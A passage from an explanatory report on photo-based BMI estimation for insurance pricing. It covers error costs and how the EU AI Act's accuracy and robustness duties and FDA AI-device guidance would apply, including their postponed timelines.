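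Whether the photograph saves money depends on how much a mistake costs. If a measurement costs £20, settling 31% of cases by photograph saves about £6 per applicant. Under the same assumptions as before, about 0.5% of all applicants would be obese people who wrongly got the standard price. If each of them costs the insurer £1,500 in lost premiums, the loss is more than £7 per applicant. The insurer would therefore lose money even if nobody cheated, without counting the cost to the people it overcharged.

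The photograph is also too imprecise to check the weight that applicants declare. If the insurer queried every estimate at least five points above the declared value, it would catch half of the people who had understated theirs by five points, but it would also query 14% of honest applicants.

### What European and American rules require

According to EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, the EU's AI Act treats software for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists the main technical duties: high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life, and their instructions must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the law describes as "inputs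 designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The article sets no numerical requirements, so a provider could declare a mean absolute error of 3.66 points and leave the customer to work out how that affects decisions at a threshold of 30. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". It is unclear whether that includes an applicant who is entitled to submit a selfie and happens to be wearing contouring make-up. A separate paragraph on errors that arise from interaction with people may cover this case. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in these provisions and hope that technical standards will fill the gaps.

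None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. The Commission may exempt them from some of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, where the product's own law protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

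A predictor already on the market when the duties begin is also exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An insurer that launched a weak predictor in 2027 could therefore have a reason not to improve it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies sorting people by health from their biometric data as high-risk, which would probably include sorting faces into obese and not obese. Inferring a person's race in this way is already illegal. Age and sex don't count as sensitive, so the draft leaves ordinary age checks out of the high-risk biometric category, and Article 15 doesn't cover them unless another listed use applies. Shen and colleagues complain that none of the age-check laws they reviewed sets a minimum for resistance to attack,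 and the draft would not change that. An age estimator that helped to price life insurance would still be high-risk because of its purpose.

Under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The guidelines aren't binding, but Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects national authorities to follow them. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines matter to insurers because they will settle which pricing models the Act covers, as Hadjistyllis (2026) points out for Europe's actuaries in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*. A neural network that reads faces ought to be one of the easier models to classify.

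In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, so an insurer's pricing software would normally be outside its remit. Its main document on AI in devices is a draft from January 2025 that covers a product's whole life, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the draft's recommendations for developers, which include testing on representative groups of people, addressing bias early and monitoring for any decline in performance after launch. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the lower-priority B-list, and the text was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*. Even a final version would be advice, since the binding rules are those for each type of device, such as the requirements for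 camera-based pulse software.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a company describe future changes to its software, and the tests each must pass, when it first applies for authorisation. A company that expected new disguises or lamps could include retraining against them in its plan, then retrain the software without applying again each time.
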